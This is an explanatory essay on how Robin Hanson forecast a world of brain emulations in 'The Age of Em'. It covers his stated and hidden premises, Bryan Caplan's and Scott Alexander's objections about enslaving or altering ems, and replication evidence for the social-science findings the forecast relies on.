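# Forecasting an emulation world by applying standard social science

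## What an emulation world is and how it has been forecast

An emulation world is a hypothetical society in which software copies of particular human brains are cheap and do most of the work. No such copy exists yet, but the economist Robin Hanson described this society in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016), including its wages, plumbing and swear words. He wanted to show that patiently applying ordinary social science to one assumed technology can produce a full picture of a future very unlike the present. Whether it can depends on the rules he followed, which are hard to understand without some knowledge of the technology.

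### Emulating a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), a roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic idea of scanning a particular brain in fine detail and then building a software model of it that, on suitable hardware, would behave in essentially the same way as the original. The roadmap takes the word "emulation" from computer science, where a simulation matches a system's outward results and an emulation also matches the internal chain of causes behind them, at some chosen level of detail.

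*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how emulation differs from imitation with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain behind it. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The difference matters to forecasters because a diary-trained model could behave in many odd ways once conditions changed, whereas emulations should respond roughly as people would, and social scientists know something about how people respond.

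Hanson often compares emulating a brain to moving old software onto a new computer. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write an imitation, or can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the program unchanged without understanding it. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told Horgan that doing this for brains would take cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. He expected all three within roughly a century. By late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had complete wiring diagrams for several adult fruit fly brains, but nobody had yet recorded the individual spikes of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

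Because engineers do not understand the brains they emulate well enough to redesign them, Hanson assumes that they can make only a limited set of tweaks to an emulation, which he calls an "em". An em therefore keeps the habits, moods and ambitions of the person it came from.

### Copying, speed and life without a body

Ems differ from people mostly in that they are software. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander picked out the three differences that most shape the forecast: ems can multiply by copying, they can run at different speeds, and they have no natural body.

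Copying an emulation requires only spare hardware. The copy starts with the same memories and skills as the original and then diverges from it, so an employer who trains one good worker can have a million. Some copies would be very short-lived. Alexander imagines an employer who lets a surgeon get one full night's sleep and then stores a copy of her. When the working surgeon tires, she finishes her operation, the employer deletes her, and the rested copy takes the next patient. Hanson calls a copy that starts work in the morning and ends or retires by the evening a "spur", and he expects spurs to do most em work.

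An em's speed depends on how much hardware it runs on. Brains work in parallel, so doubling the hardware roughly doubles both the speed and the cost. Hanson thinks this holds from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times human speed. An em at a thousand times human speed is a kilo-em. A physical body that it can control naturally has to be proportionally smaller, a millimetre or two tall. Distances also feel longer to a fast em. A signal travelling at the speed of light covers 15 kilometres and returns in about a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second, about as long as a human reaction. Kilo-ems who want to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable lag must therefore stay within about 15 kilometres of each other.

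Ems would have no bodies, so they would not suffer hunger or disease. Most would live and work in virtual reality, where luxury costs very little, while some would operate robots. They could travel as data over communication lines and keep backups of themselves. They would still have to pay for hardware, energy and support, and a subsistence wage for an em is one that just covers these costs. Slate Star Codex gives an odd example of how this could work. If a year at human speed costs $100, an em with only $10 in savings could slow to a thousandth of human speed, which costs ten cents a year, and pay for that forever out of 1 percent interest. It would then experience about one week every twenty years.

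### From a 1994 essay to a book

Hanson (1994) had already made much of this forecast in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the magazine *Extropy*. He began by conceding that the future is usually hard to foresee. For example, so many other changes will come before and alongside space travel that nobody can tell what it will mean for an ordinary person. He thought uploads, as he then called ems, were an exception, "more like a crack of dawn than a fog". He expected a sharp transition, starting on the day investors found they could make money from creating uploads. And because nobody would understand brains well enough to change them much, the new workers would still be people, about whom economists have theories. The essay also described copying, falling wages and tiny, fast bodies. Hanson calculated that a body 7 millimetres tall could house a mind running 260 times faster than ours,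 and that it would use about 16 watts and glow in air like Tinkerbell.

Fifteen years later, Hanson (2009) complained in *The economics of brain emulations* that technologists may foresee a technology in some detail but then mostly use amateur intuitions to guess what it will do to society. The workshop behind the Oxford roadmap, which Hanson attended, had deliberately left the social and economic consequences aside. Sandberg and Bostrom cited his essay for the point that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact.

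The 2016 book examined those consequences at length. The 2018 paperback has 18 percent more words and 42 percent more citations. In *Age of Em Paperback*, Hanson admits that the additions made a dense book only a little easier to read. He wanted to show that a future scenario can be analyzed in detail, by showing how many reasonable conclusions he could draw from one.

### The predicted society

Most of Hanson's ems live in a few hot, crowded cities where cooling pipes fill roughly half the volume. They work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, typically at around a thousand times human speed and for wages near subsistence. Employers copy only the most productive workers, so most ems descend from somewhere between a few hundred and a thousand human originals. All the copies of one person form a clan, which handles their finance, legal liability and politics, and which they trust more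 than we trust our families. Most ems are subjectively fifty or older, near the age of peak productivity, and they tend to be married, religious and conscientious. When a spur, a copy made for a short task, ends, ems see it as a part of themselves they have chosen not to remember rather than as a death.

In Hanson's forecast, humans end up on the margins. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that all humans must retire quickly, although as a group they are rich and grow richer. Only those who own part of the em economy share in this wealth. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, quotes Hanson's expectation that everyone else is "likely to starve". The economy doubles in size every few weeks, and the era may last only a year or two on the human calendar, or one to two thousand years for a kilo-em. Hanson does not claim to know what comes after.

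### The method as Hanson states it

A forecast of this kind starts from premises that it assumes rather than predicts. Hanson's main premise is that emulations are cheap. He also assumes that they are hard to modify and that other kinds of AI are still far from human level when emulations arrive, an assumption that looks much shakier in 2026 than it did in 2016. He then applies consensus theory, meaning simple results that most specialists in a field accept, to these premises. He asks to be judged by this standard, and told Klein that he hoped experts in each field would read the book and publicly call it a mostly reasonable application of their basic results. The Foresight Institute's (2023) summary of a later talk again describes him as applying standard academic consensus to the hypothesis of affordable emulations.

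Hanson applies the theories repeatedly, using earlier conclusions to reach later ones. For example, a standard result is that people and firms gain by clustering together, with congestion as one limit on how far they can do so. Ems can meet in virtual reality without moving their brains, which removes much of the congestion, so Hanson predicts fewer and much larger cities. Cities packed with computing hardware need a great deal of cooling, so he then works out what pipes they would need.

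When a question has no clear answer, Hanson picks the most likely option, or the simplest to analyse if several seem about equally likely. In an interview with Fitch, published as *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he compared this to looking for one's keys under the lamppost, and gave his assumption of competitive markets with little regulation as an example. Where nobody quite knows why people do something, he assumes that they will keep doing it, so ems swear because humans do. The details Hanson chose because they were probable deserve more trust than those he chose because they were easy to analyse, and his forecast contains many of both.

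He also aims to describe an equilibrium and mostly sets aside the transition to it. In an equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing their own behavior alone, as when everybody drives on the same side of the road. Equilibria tend to persist, and a theorist can often work them out without knowing the history that led to them. The transition would depend heavily on chance. Hanson told Fitch that the first ems would come from people who happened to be highly productive, willing to undergo a scan that destroys the brain, known to the first companies, and living somewhere that allowed the scan. Competition should later remove most of those peculiarities.

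The result is a conditional forecast. Hanson describes what would follow if his premises held, without predicting that they will. He told Horgan that he would leave the odds of each technology to betting markets and have other authors write up the other technologies. Because the forecast is conditional, the absence of ems cannot refute it, but people may never be able to check it against the facts.

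The forecast rests on what Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, calls a big wager: that much of what social science has found about people interacting under institutions is as universal as some concepts in physics. In his illustration, markets in the Klingon Empire would work as they did in Babylon. A transfer applies a regularity found in today's humans to different minds or conditions, and the forecast makes hundreds of them.

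### Scenario planning and science fiction

Hanson fits his conclusions into a single baseline scenario, a detailed and self-consistent description meant as the centre of a cluster of similar ones. Professional futurists more often write several. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, describe scenario building as the use of narratives to map how a technology might develop and how society might take it up, so that people can spot risks early and plan for the futures they want. Hanson says planners usually write a modest number of story-like scenarios, spread across the main uncertainties. He adds that they prefer to describe equilibria, and his own practice is somewhat similar in that respect.

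He also believes that his more direct approach "seems taboo among many professional futurists today". Baum, who reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*, doubts this. He grants that some futurists may dislike presenting a single scenario, but in his experience they are open to a wide range of approaches, and he sees no reason why they should reject this one. Both men offer only personal impressions, and the disagreement matters little because a method's popularity doesn't determine whether it is sound.

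One reason planners write several stories, according to Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, is that a single forecast is nearly certain to be wrong. Hanson agrees, and puts the chance of his exact scenario at well under one in a thousand. Sandberg sees the scenario as a vivid prototype somewhere in the middle of the possibilities, built as a tool for thinking about useful action. People tend to picture the future in what psychologists call far mode, as a tidy utopia or dystopia with few particulars. A lot of detail pushes them into near mode, where they treat it as a practical situation that somebody would have to deal with. The nearest parallel Sandberg knows is Eric Drexler's detailed designs for nanotechnology. On this account, readers should treat the scenario as a baseline and change one assumption at a time to see which conclusions still hold.

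Novelists also supply detail, and Hanson has repeatedly had to explain why he did not write a novel. He jokes that the book resembles science fiction except that it has "no plot, no characters, and it all makes sense". His more serious reason, which he gave Fitch, is that fiction persuades too easily. Readers enjoy the particulars of a story, grow attached to them, and find its thesis more plausible, even when the particulars are no evidence for it. He wanted the book to read like a history text or a business casebook. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander judged that he had succeeded, and found the effect so deadpan that he began to wonder whether Hanson was joking. Leaving out the plot does not entirely remove the danger, because details such as two pages on the swear words of the far future can also make a scenario seem more plausible.

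Anyone repeating the exercise, or checking Hanson's version of it, can start by listing the premises, including the ones that are easy to miss. They can then choose the theories, check that each still applies to an emulated mind, and derive predictions, beginning with wages, growth and speed because many of the others depend on them. The next steps are to look for other stable outcomes that the same premises would allow, decide how much confidence a chain of uncertain claims justifies, and audit the finished forecast. They can also compare the forecast with the record of earlier long-range forecasts and test its premises against events since 2016, before judging what the method can establish.

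## Stating the premises and finding the hidden ones

Hanson states his four main premises early in the book. He also relies on several unstated ones, most of which critics found by disputing particular predictions.

### The declared premises

Hanson's largest premise is that engineers can build, copy and run emulations cheaply enough for them to displace humans in most jobs. The date matters little to him. He explained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that emulations could take many centuries to arrive, as long as they come before human-level AI built by other methods and before any other disruption as large.

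He also assumes that engineers will run emulations without understanding them well enough to merge two copies that have diverged, or to cut out the part that handles music and use it alone. They can make only a limited set of tweaks, though Hanson's account of wages includes about a thousand useful ones. According to a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, he allows tweaks that at most double an em's IQ before the returns diminish. The reviewer found his reasons for expecting these tweaks to have little effect on the forecast somewhat plausible, but doubted that they would convince many skeptics. The reviewer also suggests that the premise could fail if engineers could tweak an emulated bonobo into something cleverer than a person. The brains of the workforce might then not be human, and social science about humans would be a poor guide to them.

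The argument that emulated brains would be opaque rests on an analogy with old software. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, an exchange on the Extropy mailing list, a defender of the premise argued that we don't know that the brain is more modular than ordinary programs, or that its many parts are written in one "language". Programmers who try to rejuvenate old software find it very hard and have limited success. This is a fair reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't establish how slow.

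Hanson also assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He grants that strong global coordination could restrict copying and so prevent low wages, but thinks it would need a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage. His last premise is that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. Without that lag, employers would have little reason to hire ems.

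### Asking what would reverse a prediction

Unstated premises are harder to list, because an author who relies on one often finds it too obvious to mention. A reader can look for them by asking, for each prediction, what condition would make the opposite come true. If a stated premise rules out that condition, the reader can write that premise beside the prediction. Otherwise, the forecast relies on an unstated premise.

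The prediction that wages fall close to subsistence would fail if copies stayed scarce. Governments could make them scarce by restricting copying, but Hanson assumes light regulation. Copies would also be scarce if no productive person agreed to be copied for work at such pay, and none of the four premises excludes that. So the forecast has an unstated premise that some good workers would agree. This premise is fairly safe, since a single willing person can supply a million workers.

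The forecast that ems will use spurs, copies that end after a short task, depends on a similar hidden premise. If ems thought of ending as death, they would refuse the work. Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, explained why this need not stop the practice. At least some ems would not mind ending, and they would volunteer and outcompete the rest. Copying those ems would supply the willing workers that the forecast requires.

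Hanson's predictions about character depend even more on the same choice. He expects ems to be married, religious, extraverted, agreeable and early risers because people with these traits tend to be more productive today. These predictions would be wrong if employers wanted a different sort of worker, or if the traits helped only workers who are paid and free to quit. The declared premises exclude neither possibility, and Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, thought both were likely.

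### Whether owners would copy docile people and enslave them

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on the blog Bet On It, Caplan pointed out a tension in Hanson's reasoning. Hanson argues by analogy from how humans typically behave, yet he also predicts that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans. Caplan asked why employers would not pick the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. A few days later he wrote on Econlib (2016) that "the entire analysis hinges on which people get emulated", and that no simple standard theory covers that question. This second objection is awkward for Hanson because he asks critics to judge him by how well he applied such theories.

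Hanson took Caplan to mean that every em would be fully a slave with no human personality. Caplan corrected him, saying that a large majority would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He reasoned that most people would not see ems as human, so their legal systems would not either. In *Robin's Turing Test*, also on Bet On It, he predicted that people would treat ems worse than they treat animals and closer to the way they treat videogame characters. He expected that humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. With no moral or legal barrier, humans would follow their own interest, and slavery would be one of their options.

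Slave owners in the past had a selfish reason to offer rewards as well as threats, because they could not tell how much work each slave was capable of. As Caplan pointed out in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90 percent of the workforce. An em's owner could instead find out what it is capable of by making a few dozen copies and giving them life-or-death incentives, then demand as much from all the other copies on pain of torture. Caplan expected this arrangement to last because kindness would cost more as the em economy grew, and owners who had selected for docility would have little reason to fear a revolt.

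Hanson had argued in the book that pain must be a poor motivator in advanced jobs, since modern employers almost never use it. Caplan answered that modern workers would quit. Research on motivation studies people who are free to leave, and he thought terror would work on people who cannot leave, even for complex tasks. His example was the Soviet nuclear programme, whose top scientists feared execution if they failed and quickly built Stalin a bomb. Hanson pointed to the low productivity of slave labour in Soviet and Nazi camps, and Caplan replied that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

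Caplan is right about the research on motivation. But it studied people who can resign, and ems perhaps cannot, so Hanson needs a reason to think it applies to them. The bomb scientists are much weaker evidence. With only one case, we can't separate the effect of fear from a scientist's other reasons for working hard. The case also fits badly with Caplan's expectation that ems would be docile, because these scientists were brilliant people with ordinary human personalities. If terror gets good work out of such people, an owner doesn't need docile ones. Caplan expected docility anyway because a docile slave spares the owner the expense of coercion, which is why slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers". So either enslavement or docility could happen without the other.

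Hanson's most direct reply concerns how ems begin. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he noted that the first scans destroy the brain, so either the people scanned regard ems as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody kills them against their will. He expects the first to be high earners at the peak of their careers, volunteering in a world that forbids slavery. But this argument covers only the first ems. Hanson thinks later scans will be of promising children, whose consent means less, and a volunteer of any age can misjudge what is coming. In *The Future of Slavery*, another post on the blog, he concedes that attitudes may change and that, if the law allowed slavery, a whole slave sector could be copied from one productive enslaved em. If owning slaves were profitable, one stolen copy might be enough, and Hanson predicts that most ems will fear theft of their minds,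 partly because it could lead to slavery.

Hanson wrote *The Future of Slavery* to find out whether emulations (ems) would be enslaved. After reading some of the economic literature, he concluded that an owner holds separate rights over a slave's pain, actions and income, and can combine them in different ways. Owners used pain to enforce full control in galleys, mines and cotton fields. Where work needed judgement or gave slaves chances for sabotage, owners more often gave them some discretion and a share of the proceeds. Other slaves owed a fixed payment or a percentage of their income and otherwise ran their own lives. Hanson thinks full control would suit only a few em jobs, since most would be complex, and that ordinary debt would be enough for most of the rest. An em short of money could also run more slowly instead of selling itself.

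Hanson found no data on what buyers paid for docility. In personality research, docility belongs to a trait called passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism. Neurotic people tend to be less productive. Passive people are also more agreeable, which helps in most jobs, and less open to experience, which may help or hurt. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson added that owners would value docility above every other quality only if rebellions were frequent and costly. Frequent rebellions would make slaves a bad investment, and so would extreme docility in jobs that require initiative. He thinks free workers would outcompete slaves in either case.

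Moderately docile ems would not be much of a problem for Hanson's argument. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, his first reply, he pointed out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that we still use people today as a guide to understanding them. The comparison works for ems who are somewhat more submissive than we are, but not for an em with no goals of its own.

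Low wages are Hanson's other reason to expect little slavery. An owner gains what a free worker would have earned above the cost of upkeep, which for an em is hardly anything. The Bayesian Investor review criticized Hanson for leaving it unclear whether wages would be 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent. In a comment beneath the review, someone who is evidently Hanson guesses that 10 percent is typical. If an em costs $100 to run and a free one earns $110, an owner gains at most $10, less the cost of guarding it. A reader of *The Future of Slavery* pointed out that if the margin were a tenth of a percent, even very cheap monitoring would use it up. The same reader suggested that an owner could avoid this problem by punishing one em harshly during its training and then copying it, so that every copy feared punishments that nobody would have to carry out.

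Even a small cost advantage matters in markets as competitive as those Hanson describes. A firm that pays $100 for labour that costs its rivals $110 can undersell them. Low wages therefore reduce the profit on each slave, but they don't prove that free labour would outcompete slavery. The dispute still depends on whether enslaved ems would work as well as free ones. Hanson has the better evidence on this, but nearly all of it comes from human workers, who could not be copied.

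Some of Hanson's evidence was also wrong. The economic historian Bradley Hansen, who didn't know what an em was, corrected the survey in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016). Hanson had put slaves at about 10 percent of the population of the American South, but the share was at least 25 percent in Tennessee and as high as 57 percent in South Carolina. Hanson had also written that white men fathered only 1 to 2 percent of slave babies. Hansen replied that nobody knows the figure, and that 10 percent of former slaves told African-American interviewers that their father was white. He knew of no historian who treats indentured servitude as equivalent to slavery, as Hanson seemed to. He added that well-developed credit markets had helped Southerners buy slaves.

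The correction about population weakens Hanson's argument that slaves were usually a small minority even where slavery was common. The correction about credit is more serious, because Hanson listed better credit markets among the modern trends that discourage slavery and expected them to improve further in the em world, whereas in the South credit had helped slavery grow. None of the corrections affects his claim that owners used less force in complex jobs. But they show a risk of applying many disciplines, which requires reading quickly in fields outside one's own. Hanson did so here, and a specialist found mistakes within days.

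Caplan thought that nearly all of the forecast would be wrong if he was right, while Hanson thought that rather little of it would be. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson listed predictions that he did not think depended on how robot-like ems are, at least within the usual human range: population growth that pushes wages down and economic growth up, the length of careers, the effect of traffic on city size, signal delays in virtual reality, the heavy use of spurs, and training a few copies to get many. He seems right about these, because a master who owns ems outright still has to rent hardware for them and still gains by training one and copying it.

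*Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to Caplan's check of five random pages, lists the predictions that Caplan rejected. Because Caplan thinks ems would be docile, he denies that life events would upset them, or that they would choose their own groups, disagree with each other, need excuses, or have personalities "in a human sense". Because he thinks they would be slaves, he denies that they would own anything, so humans would keep all the wealth instead of a slowly falling share. This sample suggests that if ems were docile, much of the sociology would be wrong, but the physics and a good part of the economics would still hold.

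### Whether employers would alter minds until little human remained

Owners who could not find docile people might make them, and Alexander, a psychiatrist, thought the limited tweaks in Hanson's premise would be enough to do it. Hanson had suggested that ems might suppress their sexuality with a tweak resembling castration, perhaps with an on-off switch. Alexander replied that he could already do this with a high enough dose of Paxil, an antidepressant. Tweaks would be stronger than drugs, because an em has no body to suffer side effects and an engineer could act on one small region of its brain.

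He worried most about stimulants and reward. Drugs such as Adderall focus people on their work, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. An employer who can reload a worker from a backup can ignore both. If an em drafting contracts started thinking about philosophy, its employer would raise the dose. His worry about reward was wireheading, the futurists' term for stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. Surgeons can do this today, but for an em it would take only a line of code. If employers controlled this stimulation, they could have workers who never wanted to think about anything except the job.

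Alexander considered this a more abject condition than slavery. Hanson had answered Caplan that pain is a bad way to motivate people who must think for themselves, but that answer doesn't apply to pleasure on demand, which might work better.

Alexander thinks such a world would hardly differ from what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he draws from the writer Nick Land. He imagines a car battery company that replaces its workers, its inventor and its chief executive with machines. Banks replace its human shareholders, and its customers are other companies like itself. In the end, firms trade with one another and grow, though no human wants anything they make. Ems on permanent stimulants would be people "in outline", with no thoughts beyond their work.

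This objection shows that Hanson assumes minds will stay opaque throughout the em era, even though emulation would make brain research far easier. Alexander notes that scientists today struggle to open a living brain without killing the person, and that ethical rules limit what they may try. With ems, they could run randomized trials on thousands of copies of the same subject and reload any that died. The era lasts a thousand years or more at the typical em's speed, so neuroscientists would have a long time to make a transformative discovery. The comparison with old software gives Hanson some support, because programmers can copy and rerun old code as often as they like and still find it hard to rework. But the kind of tweak Alexander describes requires no deep understanding, and doctors have found useful drugs without it, by trial and error.

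In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that the supposedly wasteful parts of a mind are useful. Breaks make workers more productive, and the gain does not seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind neglects the immediate task but finds hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and keep up with office politics, and love and sex help to form relationships. All these habits arose because they helped our ancestors to compete, so Hanson expects employers to repair and repurpose them before discarding them, though he gives no assurances about the long run. He used Alexander himself as an example, doubting that drugs to suppress sex and stray thoughts would substantially raise the productivity of a man who wrote long, careful essays while holding a demanding full-time job.

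This is convincing for ems who manage, plan or invent over many years. It is less convincing for spurs, which do most of the work in Hanson's forecast. Hanson calculates that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 percent a minute and that rest restores it at about 1 percent a minute, so a person needs roughly a tenth of the workday for breaks. He therefore expects many spurs to last about an hour. Such a spur doesn't need the break and has little time to profit from office politics. An employer might therefore keep one well-rounded em with friends and a marriage, copy it every morning, and dose the copies. Hanson's examples don't rule out this arrangement, under which minds that think about very little besides work would put in most of the working hours.

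Competition would also reward small gains in efficiency. A reader who commented on Hanson's reply said that an em who did the same work with 10 percent less processing power could take over an industry, and that whoever licensed the improvement would earn a lot. So people would keep looking for such improvements. Nobody knows how many they could make before the work began to suffer, and both men are guessing from how drugs and rest affect people with bodies.

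### Whether ems count as people

Caplan also objected that Hanson "only pretends to dodge" the question of whether ems are conscious. Hanson says he sets that question aside and asks only what em society would be like. He tells readers that he is describing the lives of their descendants, by which he means ems, but Caplan thinks almost everyone else would mean biological humans. In his summary for Econlib, Caplan estimated that humans get about 2 percent of the book and argued that a truly agnostic author would have given them about half.

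Hanson answered that these were complaints about language and emphasis. He said a book would be unreadable if it replaced "people" with a phrase about machines that act like humans. He also said very little happens to humans during the em era, so covering humans and ems equally would have made the book very short. Caplan called this explanation bizarre, because on Hanson's own account humans become fabulously rich and idle almost overnight. Caplan wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would become of their religion and politics.

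Caplan seems right that the book has a slant, but the slant affects the predictions less than he suggests. Most of them depend only on ems behaving like people, which emulations do by definition. Whether ems have experiences matters a great deal to how anyone should feel about the forecast, though it doesn't change the rent on their hardware. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he regards his own slave scenario as "a great outcome" in which humans are rich and safe and nobody suffers.

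Human beliefs about ems could change the predictions. If voters and judges in the first years think ems are people, the law may protect them, but if they think ems are mere machinery, they accept the first step of Caplan's argument that ems would be enslaved. Hanson assumes that the first volunteers will come from a world that extends its ban on slavery to their copies. That assumption doesn't follow from any economic theory.

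Ems who are fully human might also be dangerous, since humans have often robbed and killed each other. Hanson hopes that ems will leave the retired humans their property because both groups rely on the same laws and financial system. Caplan pointed out that ems experience millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing everything the humans own, and about a hundred generations passed in that year, the chance over the year would be around 40 percent. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope". Caplan expects ems to be docile, so he does not expect this disaster, but anyone who rejects that premise has to take the risk more seriously.

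The table lists the premises, including those that came out of these disputes, with the predictions that depend most on each.

| Premise | Who noticed it | What falls if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations are cheap to make and copy | Hanson, declared | Nearly everything |
| Minds stay opaque apart from small tweaks | Hanson, declared; Alexander on Slate Star Codex questioned how long it would last | Leisure, romance and most of the predictions about character |
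| Markets are competitive and lightly regulated | Hanson, declared | Wages near subsistence, very fast growth |
| Other AI is less than halfway to human level | Hanson, declared | Demand for em labour, and so most of the em economy |
| Ems own themselves and what they earn | Caplan | Em savings and wealth, the slow fall in the human share of income |
| Employers do best by copying people with ends of their own | Caplan | Friendships, chosen groups, disagreements, personality |
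| Early voters and courts regard ems as people | Caplan | Legal protection for ems, and with it their freedom |
| Ems go on sharing laws and finance with humans | Hanson, as a hope; Caplan calculated the risk | A safe and wealthy retirement for humans |

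## Choosing theories and checking that they apply to emulated minds

After fixing the premises, a forecaster has to choose which social science results to apply to them. These should be results that specialists accept for humans today, and they must also hold for workers who are software. Critics of *The Age of Em* have challenged particular results on both grounds.

### What counts as consensus

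Hanson relies on theory because nobody has data on the future. He asks critics to judge his forecasts against consensus theory, whether or not they believe the forecasts. On Overcoming Bias, he suggested that critics imagine giving his task to a large random sample of tenured social scientists, who would forecast as much of the em world as standard theory allows. Critics would then rank him against these professors on accuracy and scope. The comparison is only a thought experiment, so readers still have to check the theories one at a time.

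The theories vary widely in how well established they are. The prediction that unlimited copying lowers wages requires little more than supply and demand, and few economists would object to it. Other predictions depend on particular findings, such as how quickly mental fatigue builds up or the ages at which artists do their best work. According to a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, experimental painters, who work by trial and error, peak at about 46 to 52, while conceptual painters, who start from an idea, peak at 24 to 34. For film directors, the ranges are 45 to 63 for experimental directors and 27 to 43 for conceptual ones. The figures for experimental artists fit Hanson's expectation that most ems will be fifty or older, but if em work resembled conceptual painting, the same data would suggest that the typical em would be about thirty.

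Hanson also uses some very broad theories. Alexander lists several that recur throughout Hanson's work, including signaling (the idea that people do many things to show off their qualities) and a contrast between the attitudes of foragers and farmers. Anders Sandberg, in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, expects many elements that the book presents as uncontroversial to be highly controversial, quite often among specialists in the relevant field. He wonders in particular about the generalizations about foragers and farmers. He gives no evidence against them, but anthropologists could easily dispute a contrast that sorts thousands of societies into two groups.

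Readers can also mistake a forecaster's own enthusiasms for consensus. Baum saw this problem in the book's discussion of prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and combinatorial auctions, where people bid for packages of goods. He thought these pages contained little about ems and seemed mainly to promote using both schemes today. Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em* that futurists habitually imagine better machines without imagining better institutions. He expects a more competitive world to adopt more efficient institutions too.

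He has a point about the habit. But even if competition does favour efficient institutions, someone still has to show that these two are the efficient ones. Alexander credits Hanson with inventing prediction markets and says he has promoted them for decades with varying success, which suggests that most specialists don't accept the idea. Alexander also calls the general assumption dangerous, because similar reasoning led a forecaster in 1900 to expect English to drop the letters C, X and Q.

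### How often published findings hold up

When a forecast depends on a published finding rather than a textbook principle, it helps to know how often such findings hold up when tested again. The best recent evidence comes from SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) summarizes its results. The researchers drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields including economics, management, psychology and sociology.

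In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues report that teams tested 274 of these claims, from 164 papers, on new data. The teams found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 55 percent of the claims and, after weighting for papers with several claims, 49 percent of the papers. The typical replication had a better than 99 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so small samples can't explain the failures. The rate ranged from 42.5 to 63.1 percent across disciplines, though some of those estimates are very uncertain. Thirteen ways of judging success gave rates between 29 and 75 percent.

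The size of the effects matters even more to Hanson's forecast. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Hanson bases his predictions that ems will be married, religious and early risers on correlations of this kind. Suppose employers pick someone whose productivity is five standard deviations above average, roughly one person in 3.5 million. If the relation is linear, a trait that correlates with productivity at 0.25 would on average be 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in people that productive. At 0.10, it would be only half a standard deviation above. Ems would still tend to have the traits Hanson predicts, but many would lack them.

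Analysts often disagree even when they use the same data. The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE had at least five independent analysts reanalyze the original data from each of 100 papers. About 74 percent of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite. No field did consistently better across all the tests, so a forecaster can't solve the problem by citing economists instead of psychologists.

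These figures don't cast doubt on supply and demand. SCORE tested individual claims, most of which aren't consensus theory, and journals have tightened their rules since 2018. But a forecast with hundreds of predictions is bound to use many such claims. A forecaster who can't rerun the studies can instead ask several researchers whether they expect a finding to hold up. By the best-performing measures, people in SCORE predicted the outcomes correctly 76 to 78 percent of the time. None of the three automated methods was consistently effective.

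### The case of near and far thinking

Hanson relies on construal level theory, which has had an unusually large test. It holds that people think more abstractly about whatever seems distant from them in time, space, social connection or likelihood. A year before a friend's wedding, you are in the far mode of thought and think of love and well-dressed guests. The day before, you are in the near mode and wonder what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

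Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested the theory in 78 laboratories with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. They randomly assigned each person to the near or distant version of an experiment on one kind of distance. A standard questionnaire then measured how abstractly people described actions. For time and space, the researchers repeated well-known studies. They found no suitable studies to repeat for the other two distances, so they adapted the same design. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and positive numbers agree with the theory.

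| Kind of distance | Original study | New result | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social | none | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | none | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

The backward result for social distance seems to come from the questionnaire, whose abstract and concrete answers also differed in how pleasant they sounded. When the team corrected for this, the effect fell to almost zero.

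Earlier work had already raised doubts. In *An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation*, McCarthy, Hartnett and colleagues had several laboratories repeat a study of whether distance widens the gap between impressions of "warm" and "cold" people. Calderon and colleagues list this among the replications that found either no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They also describe a reanalysis of the older literature that estimated an average effect near zero after correcting for bias.

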